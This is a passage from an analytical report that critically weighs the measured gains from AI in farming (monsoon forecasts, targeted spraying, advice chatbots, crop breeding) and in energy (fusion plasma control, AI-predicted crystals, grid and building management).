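Indian farmers without irrigation wait for the summer monsoon before they sow. If they sow after a first burst of rain and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. If they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent local forecasts of the monsoon's arrival by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states.

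Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain how they built the forecasts. They counted the monsoon as having arrived at the first five-day wet spell that no ten-day dry spell followed within a month. No AI weather model can forecast rain that far ahead, so they combined ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM with 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. The records stand in for what a sensible farmer already expects. In one area at about 18° north, the monsoon arrives in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. But a farmer who has seen no monsoon by 26 June can rule out all the years in which it came earlier:

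chance it arrives next week = share of years it arrives that week / share of years it has not yet arrived

The result is about 42%, which implies that the monsoon has not yet arrived on 26 June in roughly one year in five. Beyond a week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple calculation, but the combination did. On past seasons, the combination's error score was about 15% better than the calculation's a week ahead, and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks.

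The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the stall, but in seven of the 28 areas that received them, the rains had arrived before the first message went out.

The effect of the messages is less clear. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31% to 52% of farmers surveyed by phone in two states had adjusted their planting. The survey had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their planting every year. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes an experiment in the state of Odisha that assigned areas at random to two groups. Both groups got the texts and one also got voice calls, so the experiment can only measure what the calls added.

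In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI monsoon forecasting system. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) and issues forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, with an error margin of about four days. By August, AI weather advice had reached about 52.8 million farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). The minister responsible told parliament that the government had not comprehensively assessed its effect.

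Farmers who know when the monsoon will arrive still don't know how much rain will follow. ICAR-CRIDA's *NAAS Bulletin 31 August 2026* (2026) reports that rainfall was 14% below normal by the end of August, and a farmer who sowed on the right day could still lose the crop.

### What farmers do with a forecast

The best evidence on farmers' behaviour comes from a forecast that did not use the 2025 AI system. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast from the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, about 40 days before the monsoon. Farmers in another 100 received nothing, and those in the remaining 50 were offered insurance.

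The forecast was for an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The table compares each group with similar farmers who got no forecast. Its results come from the trial paper and from *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

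| What farmers had expected | Land planted | Farm profit (imprecise) |
|---|---|---|
| Early rain | Down 22% | Down $341 |
| Rain at about the usual time | No change | No change |
| Late rain | Up 21% | Up $493 |

A fall in profit isn't necessarily a failure here, because these farmers had been about to put too much money into a season that was worse than they expected. Some seem to have turned to other businesses instead, although chance could explain that result. Floods in July also made the profit figures harder to interpret. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's yields or profits can't show whether a forecast was useful, because a farmer who insures against a drought that never comes has still made a sensible choice.

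Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all the farmers who got the forecast, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. People in the comparison villages ate $13.22 worth of food a month, so the gain is about 93 cents per person a month, or some $55 a year for a family of five. That is a real improvement for a poor household. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank claim that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the same state "up to" $560, about ten times as much.

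The trial covered only one year, and the forecast was right. Tests on past seasons suggest it is right about 73% of the time. In the other years, farmers who trusted it would have planted too much or too little, and a fair estimate of its value has to include those years.

### Spraying only the weeds

Farmers usually spray herbicide over a whole field, although weeds may cover only a small part of it. John Deere, the American machinery maker, sells See & Spray, a system with cameras along a boom 120 feet (37 metres) wide. A specialised image model, trained on labelled pictures of crops and weeds, examines each frame and opens only the nozzles that are about to pass over a weed. At 15 miles an hour, with a camera that sees 1.5 metres ahead of its nozzle, the system has less than a quarter of a second to do this. A green weed is fairly easy to find on bare soil but much harder to find among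 green soybean plants, which is why the system needs machine learning.

The farmer sets the system's sensitivity. At a low setting, it sprays only when it detects a weed with high confidence, which saves more herbicide but misses more weeds.

John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reported an average herbicide saving of 59% on more than a million acres, and John Deere (2025) reported nearly 50% on five million acres the following year. The second figure leaves out residual herbicides, which stop seeds from sprouting and so have to cover soil where the camera detects no weeds. Deere also measures its savings in gallons of "herbicide mix", most of which is water.

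Independent trials found similar savings, but also a drawback that Deere's headline figures leave out. Lovett (2025), in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, describes a three-year University of Arkansas trial in soybeans, on a test machine from Deere's subsidiary Blue River. Herbicide use fell by 43% to 59%. At the low setting, however, the population of Palmer amaranth, a weed that often resists herbicides, grew by 280% a year, which would multiply it 55-fold in three years. The low setting also raised yields by about 4 bushels an acre, perhaps 8% of a typical American crop, probably because the herbicide did less damage to the soybeans. A farmer who looked only at the first harvest would therefore wrongly choose the low setting.

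The high setting saved $30.49 an acre over the season with no extra risk. At that rate a $25,000 upgrade pays for itself after 819 acres and a $75,000 one after 2,460. Deere also charges $5 an acre in a growing crop and waives the fee if the system saves nothing, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). The fee is about a sixth of the saving.

Targeted spraying saves less on small fields because weeds grow thickest at the edges. A strip 10 metres wide around the edge takes up 16% of a square 15-acre field, a common size in Pennsylvania, but only 5% of a 160-acre one. Targeted spraying can also miss more weeds. Temple reports in *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* that it hit 83% of weeds in Penn State University trials, while ordinary spraying hit 97%, so the targeted system missed nearly six times as many.

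Savings estimates for whole farms also need checking. Montana State University's *Targeted Herbicide Applications in Montana Fallow Fields* finds savings of about $44 an acre on land left unplanted for a season, then multiplies this by the state's average farm size to get more than $100,000 a farm. An average-sized farm would have to leave all its land unplanted to save that much, so it would have no crops to sell that season.

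### Advice by phone and chatbot

Governments employ advisers to visit farmers, but far too few to reach hundreds of millions of smallholdings. Digital Green, a non-profit that works with OpenAI, makes Farmer.Chat, which answers questions by text, voice or video in 15 languages (Sharma, 2026, in *FarmerChat App By Digital Green India Lets Farmers Assess And Improve Their*).

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar work. Software turns the farmer's speech into text and translates it. A general-purpose language model then writes an answer using a library of farming documents and local weather, soil and market data. The software translates the answer and reads it aloud. Each step can introduce mistakes. If speech recognition, both translations and the answer were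 each right 95% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, the farmer would get a correct reply about 81% of the time.

Published accuracy figures are much higher, but developers usually measure their own products. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025), by the BharatGen Team, gives an accuracy of 97.53% for the team's Indian chatbot, Krishi Sathi. Getting 79 answers right out of 81 would produce the same figure, so the test may have been small. Users of BharatVistaar, the Indian government's advice platform, have asked about 24 questions each, according to IndiAgri's figures. Even at 97.53% accuracy, a farmer who asks that many has a 45% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which compares farming assistants, reports that Farmer.Chat's access rules restricted independent evaluation.

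Most cost estimates predate chatbots. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites an average cost of $1.75 per farmer a year across 15 digital advice services in 2021. Digital Green advertises that it cut the cost of getting a farmer to adopt a better practice from $35 to $3.50, but J-PAL's *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world* attributes those figures to the organisation's earlier video programme, so they don't show what its chatbot, Farmer.Chat, costs.

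Researchers have measured how simpler phone services affect yields and incomes. The weather trials come from the Innovation Commission's *Digital Agriculture* (2023), the sugar cane trial from J-PAL's *Phone-based technology for agricultural information delivery*, and the rice trial from *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025).

| Service | Result in a randomised trial |
|---|---|
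| Text reminders to Kenyan sugar cane growers | Yields up about 8% in the first season, no effect in the second |
| Digital advice to rice farmers in eastern India (13,675 in the trial) | A modest rise in yield and a large fall in the chance of losing a crop |
| Next-day weather forecasts by text in Benin | $104 to $356 a year per farmer, before costs |
| Weather and price texts in Colombia | $104 to $281 a year saved on labour, imprecise |

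The sugar cane result shows the risk of judging any service on one season. But the messages in that trial cost 30 cents per farmer, so small gains can justify them. At that price, texting 38 million farmers would cost about $11 million. The programme would break even if one household in 180 gained $55 a year, the gain seen in Telangana.

Chatbots should do better than fixed messages, since a farmer can ask about the specific pest she sees. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an ongoing experiment that will test this with Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages. It measures productivity and income and runs until the end of March 2027. Until then the evidence consists mainly of satisfaction surveys, such as an 800-farmer study that Collis and colleagues cite, and farmers can be satisfied with advice that doesn't improve their harvest.

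### Breeding better crops

To breed better wheat, breeders cross two good plants, grow their descendants for several generations, and test the best in the field. Genomic prediction lets them choose earlier. Researchers measure the yield of hundreds or thousands of plants and read their DNA at many points. A specialised model then learns how much each DNA variant raises or lowers yield. Breeders can use it to estimate a seedling's yield from its DNA without waiting for it to grow.

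Breeders calculate progress with this formula:

gain per year = i × r × σ / L

Here i measures how strictly the breeder selects, r is the accuracy of selection, σ is the genetic variation among the plants, and L is the length of a cycle in years. Suppose field testing has an accuracy of 0.8 and takes five years a cycle, while prediction from DNA has an accuracy of 0.5 and takes two. Progress per year rises by 56%, from 0.16iσ to 0.25iσ, even though each selection is less accurate. This approach has worked in dairy cattle. Breeders once had to wait for a bull's daughters to give milk before they could judge him. García-Ruiz and colleagues found in 2016 that DNA prediction had raised yearly genetic gains in American Holsteins' milk yields by 50% to 100%.

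New crop varieties still have to be tested in the field for more than one season, because yield depends on weather, soil and disease, which change from year to year. The European Union normally requires two years of official trials before it lists a new variety of a major crop, and growers then have to multiply the seed. If crossing and selection take six years, and trials and seed multiplication take four, cutting the first stage to two years reduces the total from ten years to six. The AI model also needs new field data, because its predictions get worse as the plants become less like those it was trained on.

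Newer AI has improved this method less than one might expect. In 2019, Azodi and colleagues compared techniques on 18 traits in six plant species. Neural networks were not the best for any trait, and older statistical models, which add up the effects of DNA variants, did as well or better. Larger datasets may change that.

One of the clearest gains in farmers' fields comes from drought-tolerant maize that the seed company Pioneer bred partly with genomic prediction. Its scientists reported in 2015 that the new hybrids yielded 6.5% more than others where water was short and 1.9% more in good conditions. Pioneer was testing its own product, but it did so on thousands of farms.

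### Which farms can use these tools

The US Census Bureau's survey of AI in business leaves out farms, so the best official figures concern older digital tools. The US Department of Agriculture found that 70% of large crop farms (those with at least $1 million a year in income before expenses) and 52% of midsize ones used automatic steering in 2023. Only 27% of all American farms used any precision-farming technology that year. Large farms will probably adopt AI sprayers first as well. Farm Equipment's *Deere Reports Growth in See and Spray and Planter Technology Adoption* reports that about a third of the North American sprayers on order from Deere in August 2026 included the See and Spray system. The system covered five million acres in 2025, under 3% of the land American farmers plant with maize, soybeans and cotton.

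India's farm census of 2015–16 found an average holding of about 1.1 hectares, or 2.7 acres. About 300 farms of that size would have to share a sprayer to reach the 819 acres at which the cheaper upgrade pays off. Contractors who spray for many farms could make that possible, but tools that need only a phone suit smallholders best.

A text message works on any handset, but a farmer needs a smartphone and a data connection to send a chatbot a video. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) promotes advice in local languages on basic smartphones, yet BharatVistaar had served about 300,000 farmers by August 2026, compared with the 52.8 million who had received weather advice. The 2025 forecasts went out in five languages. Texts are little use to people who can't read, so Odisha tried voice calls.

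Farmers also have to believe the advice. In Telangana, fewer than 10% of farmers got weather information from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers. Burlig and colleagues delivered their forecast through a crop research institute with a good reputation there, so a text from an unknown number might have less effect.

Lack of local data is a bigger problem for chatbots than for forecasts. Collis and colleagues call for shared farming data and better speech and translation tools for the languages farmers speak. Aitken and colleagues found that their monsoon system lost little accuracy with fewer years of rain records. That is encouraging for the plan, reported in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, to extend such forecasts to 30 countries within two years.

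### Measured gains against a second Green Revolution

In a 2024 essay, Amodei raised the possibility of an AI-driven "second Green Revolution". New varieties, fertiliser and irrigation more than tripled India's wheat yields between the mid-1960s and 2000, during the first Green Revolution. The largest yield gains researchers have measured from the tools above are under 10%. Some of those gains lasted one season, and others came from phone services that used no AI.

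Several of the benefits are worthwhile gains in income and safety that add little to the world's food supply. Targeted spraying mostly saves farmers money, and a good forecast may lead a farmer to plant less.

Breeding has the best chance of doing more, because each new variety builds on the last. Suppose breeding raises a crop's yield by 1% a year and better prediction raises that to 1.5%. After 25 years, yields would be 45% higher instead of 28%, or about 13% more food from the same land.

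## Energy

Hassabis hoped for advances in fusion, batteries and superconductors. Fusion power needs a machine that nobody has yet built, while better batteries and superconductors need new materials. AI can also help to run existing power stations, grids and buildings, where an ordinary meter can show whether it works.

### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they join in useful numbers only at around 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. No solid container can hold the plasma, but a magnetic field can, because the plasma's particles carry electric charge. The most common machine for this is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel surrounded by magnetic coils.

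A plasma with a tall, narrow cross-section keeps its heat better, but it is unstable. If it drifts upwards, the field pushes it further up, and it can hit the wall within milliseconds, so the coils need constant correction. In a conventional system, a computer works out the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors, and separate controllers adjust its position, current and shape. Engineers have to redesign much of this for each new shape.

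Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the separate controllers with one neural network. The team came from DeepMind, as Google's laboratory was then called, and the Swiss Plasma Center, and Hassabis was a co-author. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. Ten thousand times per simulated second, it read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils. The simulator calculated how the plasma would move, and a program scored how close the result was to the shape and current that the researchers wanted. Training adjusted the network to raise the total:

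total score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r is the score at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count a little less. A larger second network estimated future scores only during training, so the controller stayed small enough to respond in under a ten-thousandth of a second. The researchers also varied uncertain quantities, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, so that the controller would not depend on one exact simulation.

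They then ran the network, with no further training, on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne whose pulses last about two seconds. A conventional system formed the plasma before the network took control. The network held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment it held two plasmas in the vessel at once. This was a hard test because any serious error in the simulator would have caused the network to lose the plasma. Conventional controllers had already been holding plasmas in tokamaks for decades, so the main gain was that researchers could try a new shape with much less engineering.

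Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), cut shape errors by up to 65% in simulation and training time by at least two thirds, then tested the improved controllers on TCV. Other groups have applied the idea to larger machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, that skips the usual calculation of the plasma's shape. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used AI on the same machine to predict, up to 300 milliseconds ahead, a disturbance that lets heat escape, and to avoid it. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work for three Chinese machines.

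Shutting down a plasma often sets off instabilities. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues trained a model on only 311 earlier pulses to make shutdown safer, and the shutdowns it helped to plan were measurably better. Learned control is still not everyday practice. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a related method, but leaves its use in routine operations to future work.

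### What control cannot solve

In October 2025, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had agreed to work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company that is building a tokamak called SPARC. CFS will use TORAX, Google DeepMind's free plasma simulator, to plan SPARC's operation, and the two companies will test whether AI can help run it. SPARC was then due to be fully on in late 2026 or early 2027. In an August post on the company's blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) still described net energy as something SPARC would achieve. The partnership has therefore had no opportunity to produce results on SPARC.

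Only one machine has so far produced net fusion energy, and it uses lasers instead of a magnetic field. Net energy means that Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma, is above 1, which doesn't account for losses in the heaters and turbines. If the heaters turn 40% of their electricity into heat in the plasma, and the turbines turn 40% of all the heat that comes out into electricity, Q must exceed about 5 before the plant can power even its own heaters.

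Fusion power requires good control of the plasma, but it also faces other obstacles. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons that damage the vessel's walls, and engineers have to expose new wall materials to such neutrons for long periods before they can trust the materials.

Fuel is another difficulty. A plant producing 1 gigawatt of fusion heat all year would burn about 56 kg of tritium, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. Plants will have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has yet done this at the scale of a power plant. In *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026), Commonwealth Fusion Systems announces that it is joining a British research programme on the problem.

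Cost could matter most. If a 1-gigawatt plant costs $8 billion and its investors want 8% a year for 30 years, repaying them takes about $90 per megawatt-hour when the plant runs 90% of the time, and $135 when it runs 60% of the time. Better control could lower this figure, since fewer lost plasmas mean more running time. But the International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new projects in 2024 at $34 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind and $43 for solar. Fusion electricity would be worth more because plants would run at night and in still weather, but it would not necessarily be cheap. Investors are still willing to fund it. Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reports the company's latest round in July.

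### How a computer proposes a crystal

Batteries, solar cells and many catalysts depend on crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Most combinations of elements that one can write down would fall apart into other compounds, so a search has to begin with stability. Chemists estimate it with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, which gives the energy of any proposed arrangement of atoms. They then compare:

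margin = energy of the candidate − energy of the best competing mixture

The competing mixture consists of known compounds that together contain the same elements in the same proportions as the candidate. If the mixture has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom and the candidate has −2.03, the margin is −0.03 and the calculation predicts that the candidate is stable. Chemists call the set of lowest-energy mixtures the *convex hull*. Finding a new compound with lower energy can remove earlier ones from the hull.

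These calculations are slow, and AI helps by avoiding most of them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that generated more than a billion candidates, mainly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network that treats a crystal as a web of connected atoms predicted each candidate's energy, and only the promising ones went on to the full calculation. The network then trained on the results before the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that the full calculation found stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

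GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals that were more stable than the competing mixtures known in 2021. Most no longer counted as stable once the other new candidates were included in the comparison, which left 381,000, compared with 48,000 stable crystals known before. Researchers elsewhere had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which is good evidence that the method can predict real crystals, though they make up 0.2% of the 381,000.

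GNoME's network predicts energies to within 0.011 electronvolts per atom of the calculation it imitates. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calculation itself is typically wrong by a few hundredths of an electronvolt, about as much as the stability margin of most compounds.

### How many of the crystals were new

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked for compounds on the list that were new, believable and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. They picked ten entries at random and found that each matched a known crystal structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about 74% of the entries had such a match, the chance of finding ten out of ten would be below 5%.

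The usual reason is that the calculation assumes perfect order. Dysprosium and holmium, for example, are so alike that in a real crystal their atoms share the same positions at random. The calculation uses a small repeating pattern at absolute zero, so it puts each element in its own place, which makes the result look like a new structure. Heat favours the random version, which chemists often know already. The symmetry of the predictions supports this explanation. The two most common types of symmetry in the main database of real crystals cover about 16% of its entries, but only about 2% of GNoME's.

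About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, are also useless because they contain radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium. Actinium is too scarce to supply a battery industry, since a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of its longest-lived isotope.

Google's team singled out 528 possible lithium conductors for solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the examples contain elements that tend to break down at a battery's voltage. They still call the approach sound and expect Google's full list to hold some truly new compounds. Even if only 1% of its entries were new, that would be nearly 4,000 compounds. These could be valuable because, in their view, most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds that chemists already have on record.

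*AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a repost of a Chemical & Engineering News article from December 2025, reports calls to retract the 2023 paper because many of its crystals were duplicates.

### The A-Lab and later laboratory tests

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a team at Berkeley published what looked like the missing proof. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and X-ray the result. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the expected one and changes the recipe if they differ. The team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

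In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which elements share positions, mistaken for new ones. Cheetham and Seshadri found the same mistake in GNoME. Leeman and colleagues also said that the software had accepted poor matches between patterns and had not checked whether a mixture of known compounds would fit just as well.

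The Berkeley team published an *Author Correction* in 2026. After checking the patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The two sides now disagree less than it appears, because the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of the target, which Leeman and colleagues would not call the predicted compound. The robots worked, but the team no longer claims that the compounds were all new to science, the claim that had made the A-Lab famous.

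The best recent test is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann et al., 2026), in which physicists at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases (not GNoME's) listed as stable or nearly so. Eight formed the predicted structure or a close relative, but three of those eight were already known. By the strictest standard, which requires the predicted structure in a compound that nobody had reported, three were new. All three contain platinum, which is expensive, so they seem unlikely to make energy cheaper.

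They also collect earlier tests by Gautier, Narayan and Prein and their colleagues, whose results vary enormously:

| Test | Compounds tried | New compounds with the predicted structure |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues, one well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues, public databases | 34 | 3 |
| Prein and colleagues, public databases | 16 | 1 at most |
| Narayan and colleagues, sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 |

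Gautier's group chose compounds with large stability margins. Among the six that came out pure, the smallest margin was about five times the typical one for the compounds that formed in Florida. The Florida team found that three simple checks would have picked out its own successes: a low predicted chance of disorder, a margin below the hull, and a structure that is stable against vibration in simulation. Eleven of the 34 targets pass all three checks, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. The checks will probably work less well on new targets, because the team derived them from the same 34 results. Still, raising the success rate from 24% to 73% would be worth more than a longer list of candidates. Scannell and Bosley found the same for drugs, where a better test can be worth more than a much bigger search.

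Testing is the slow step here too. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try GNoME's 381,000 crystals. A hundred laboratories could do it in about three years, at considerable expense.

Robots look better when they improve a material that chemists already know. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a system that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting perovskite nanocrystals, tuned them to six target colours and scaled up production 30-fold. Instruments can measure success in such work, and nobody has to argue about whether the material is new. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) calls it an open challenge to run laboratories like this at scale for solids that need furnaces.

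No crystal from GNoME's list or the A-Lab is known to be on sale. It is too early to judge the research by this, because even successful materials take years to reach the market. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, eleven years after researchers had shown that the key material, lithium cobalt oxide, worked. But nobody can yet point to cheaper batteries or solar panels as a return on this research, and MIT has disavowed the study that seemed to measure such returns inside a company.

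### Running the grid and cooling buildings

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators pay power stations to stand ready in case a forecast is wrong. If an operator keeps 2,000 megawatts in reserve at $10 per megawatt per hour, a better forecast that lets it keep 10% less would save $17.5 million a year. Day-ahead demand forecasts for large grids are usually within a few per cent already, so AI has more room to improve forecasts of wind and solar output.

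The measured results are encouraging, but they depend on the comparison:

| Use of AI | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Google's wind farms 36 hours ahead (2019) | About 20% more valuable electricity | Promising the grid nothing in advance |
| Forecasting Britain's solar output a day ahead (2019) | About a third more accurate | The grid operator's previous method |
| Cooling Google's data centres (2018) | About 30% less energy for cooling | The same centres' past record |
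| Cooling two commercial buildings (2022) | 9% and 13% less energy | The buildings' existing control programs |

The wind result is the weakest, because most owners of wind farms already forecast their output by other means and sell it in advance. The experiment in commercial buildings is the best guide to what others could expect, because Google DeepMind and Trane, a maker of cooling equipment, ran it in buildings that were in use and compared the AI with controls that engineers had already tuned. Comparing a building's bills before and after is less reliable, since a cool summer or an empty floor also cuts the bill.

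Cooling uses about a tenth of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency. If every building cut its cooling electricity by 10%, the saving would be 1% of world use, about two thirds of what data centres use. But many buildings lack the sensors and automatic valves that such a system needs, and installing them costs far more than the software.

Grid connections offer a larger potential benefit. Before a new solar farm or power station can connect, engineers simulate the grid with it in place, under many combinations of weather and demand, and with each important line out of service in turn. Testing 1,000 possible failures under 20 combinations takes 20,000 simulations, and engineers may have to start again if another project in the queue drops out. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project completed in 2023 had waited nearly five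 years between requesting a connection and starting commercial operation.

In 2025 David Rosner of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reported that software from the company Pearl Street had taken ten days to reproduce a study that took a Midwestern grid operator nearly two years by hand, with similar results. This speedup is one of the most impressive in the field, although the software mostly automates conventional calculations and learns little from data. Google and PJM, the largest American grid operator, began a similar project with AI that year. If the study took two of the five years needed to connect a project to the grid, making it instant would still leave a three-year wait for permits, equipment and construction.

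### The Genesis Mission

The largest public attempt to speed up science with AI is the US government's Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Several agencies are contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). The mission's $5 billion is less than 1% of what four technology companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

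In July the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects of its Genesis Mission, which involve 342 institutions. *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026) lists among them a $60 million effort to use AI to design nuclear plants faster, make them safer and cut their cost. Further awards in October brought the first year's total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These totals count awards rather than discoveries, which would be unlikely from projects only a few months old.

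Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. The mission will need a measure that is hard to inflate. If it counted papers, it could meet its goal without producing any new science, since monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in only two years. The department was also reportedly diverting research money to Genesis, though Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes this. Any work that lost its funding would have to be subtracted from the gains.

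### Where general-purpose models come in

Specialised models or conventional software produced nearly all of the results above. The network that controls a plasma does only that task, and GNoME predicts only the energy of crystals. Energy researchers began using general-purpose models more recently, mostly as assistants. The Florida physicists used Claude to write their analysis code, fit X-ray patterns and search the literature, but chose the final interpretations themselves.

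Pires and colleagues gave a general-purpose model more freedom. They connected Claude Code to a database of about 15 million crystal calculations that their group had built over a decade, along with specialised models and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions. They asked for a solar-cell material that was cheap, non-toxic, untried in a cell and possible to make. Claude first chose a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur, but dropped it when the table showed that making it would release too little energy to keep its atoms in order. After 4 minutes and 20 seconds it settled on Sr₂ZnP₂, made of strontium, zinc and phosphorus, and wrote a plan for making it. Its estimate of how the material absorbs light was close to the researchers' later calculation.

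With only a web search, the same model suggested materials that the literature already discussed, so much of the result is due to the database. Each answer came from a single run, which shows what the system can do but not how often it does it. The reaction table is also a poor guide to recipes. Ranking recipes by the energy released did worse than chance at picking the ingredients that chemists actually use, because the most energetic reactions involve substances that nobody handles in air.

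Claude's choice, Sr₂ZnP₂, is also not entirely new. Chemists made it once, in 2011, and found half of its zinc positions empty. Claude found no record of anyone measuring how it absorbs light or putting it in a solar cell, and researchers will have to do both in a laboratory.
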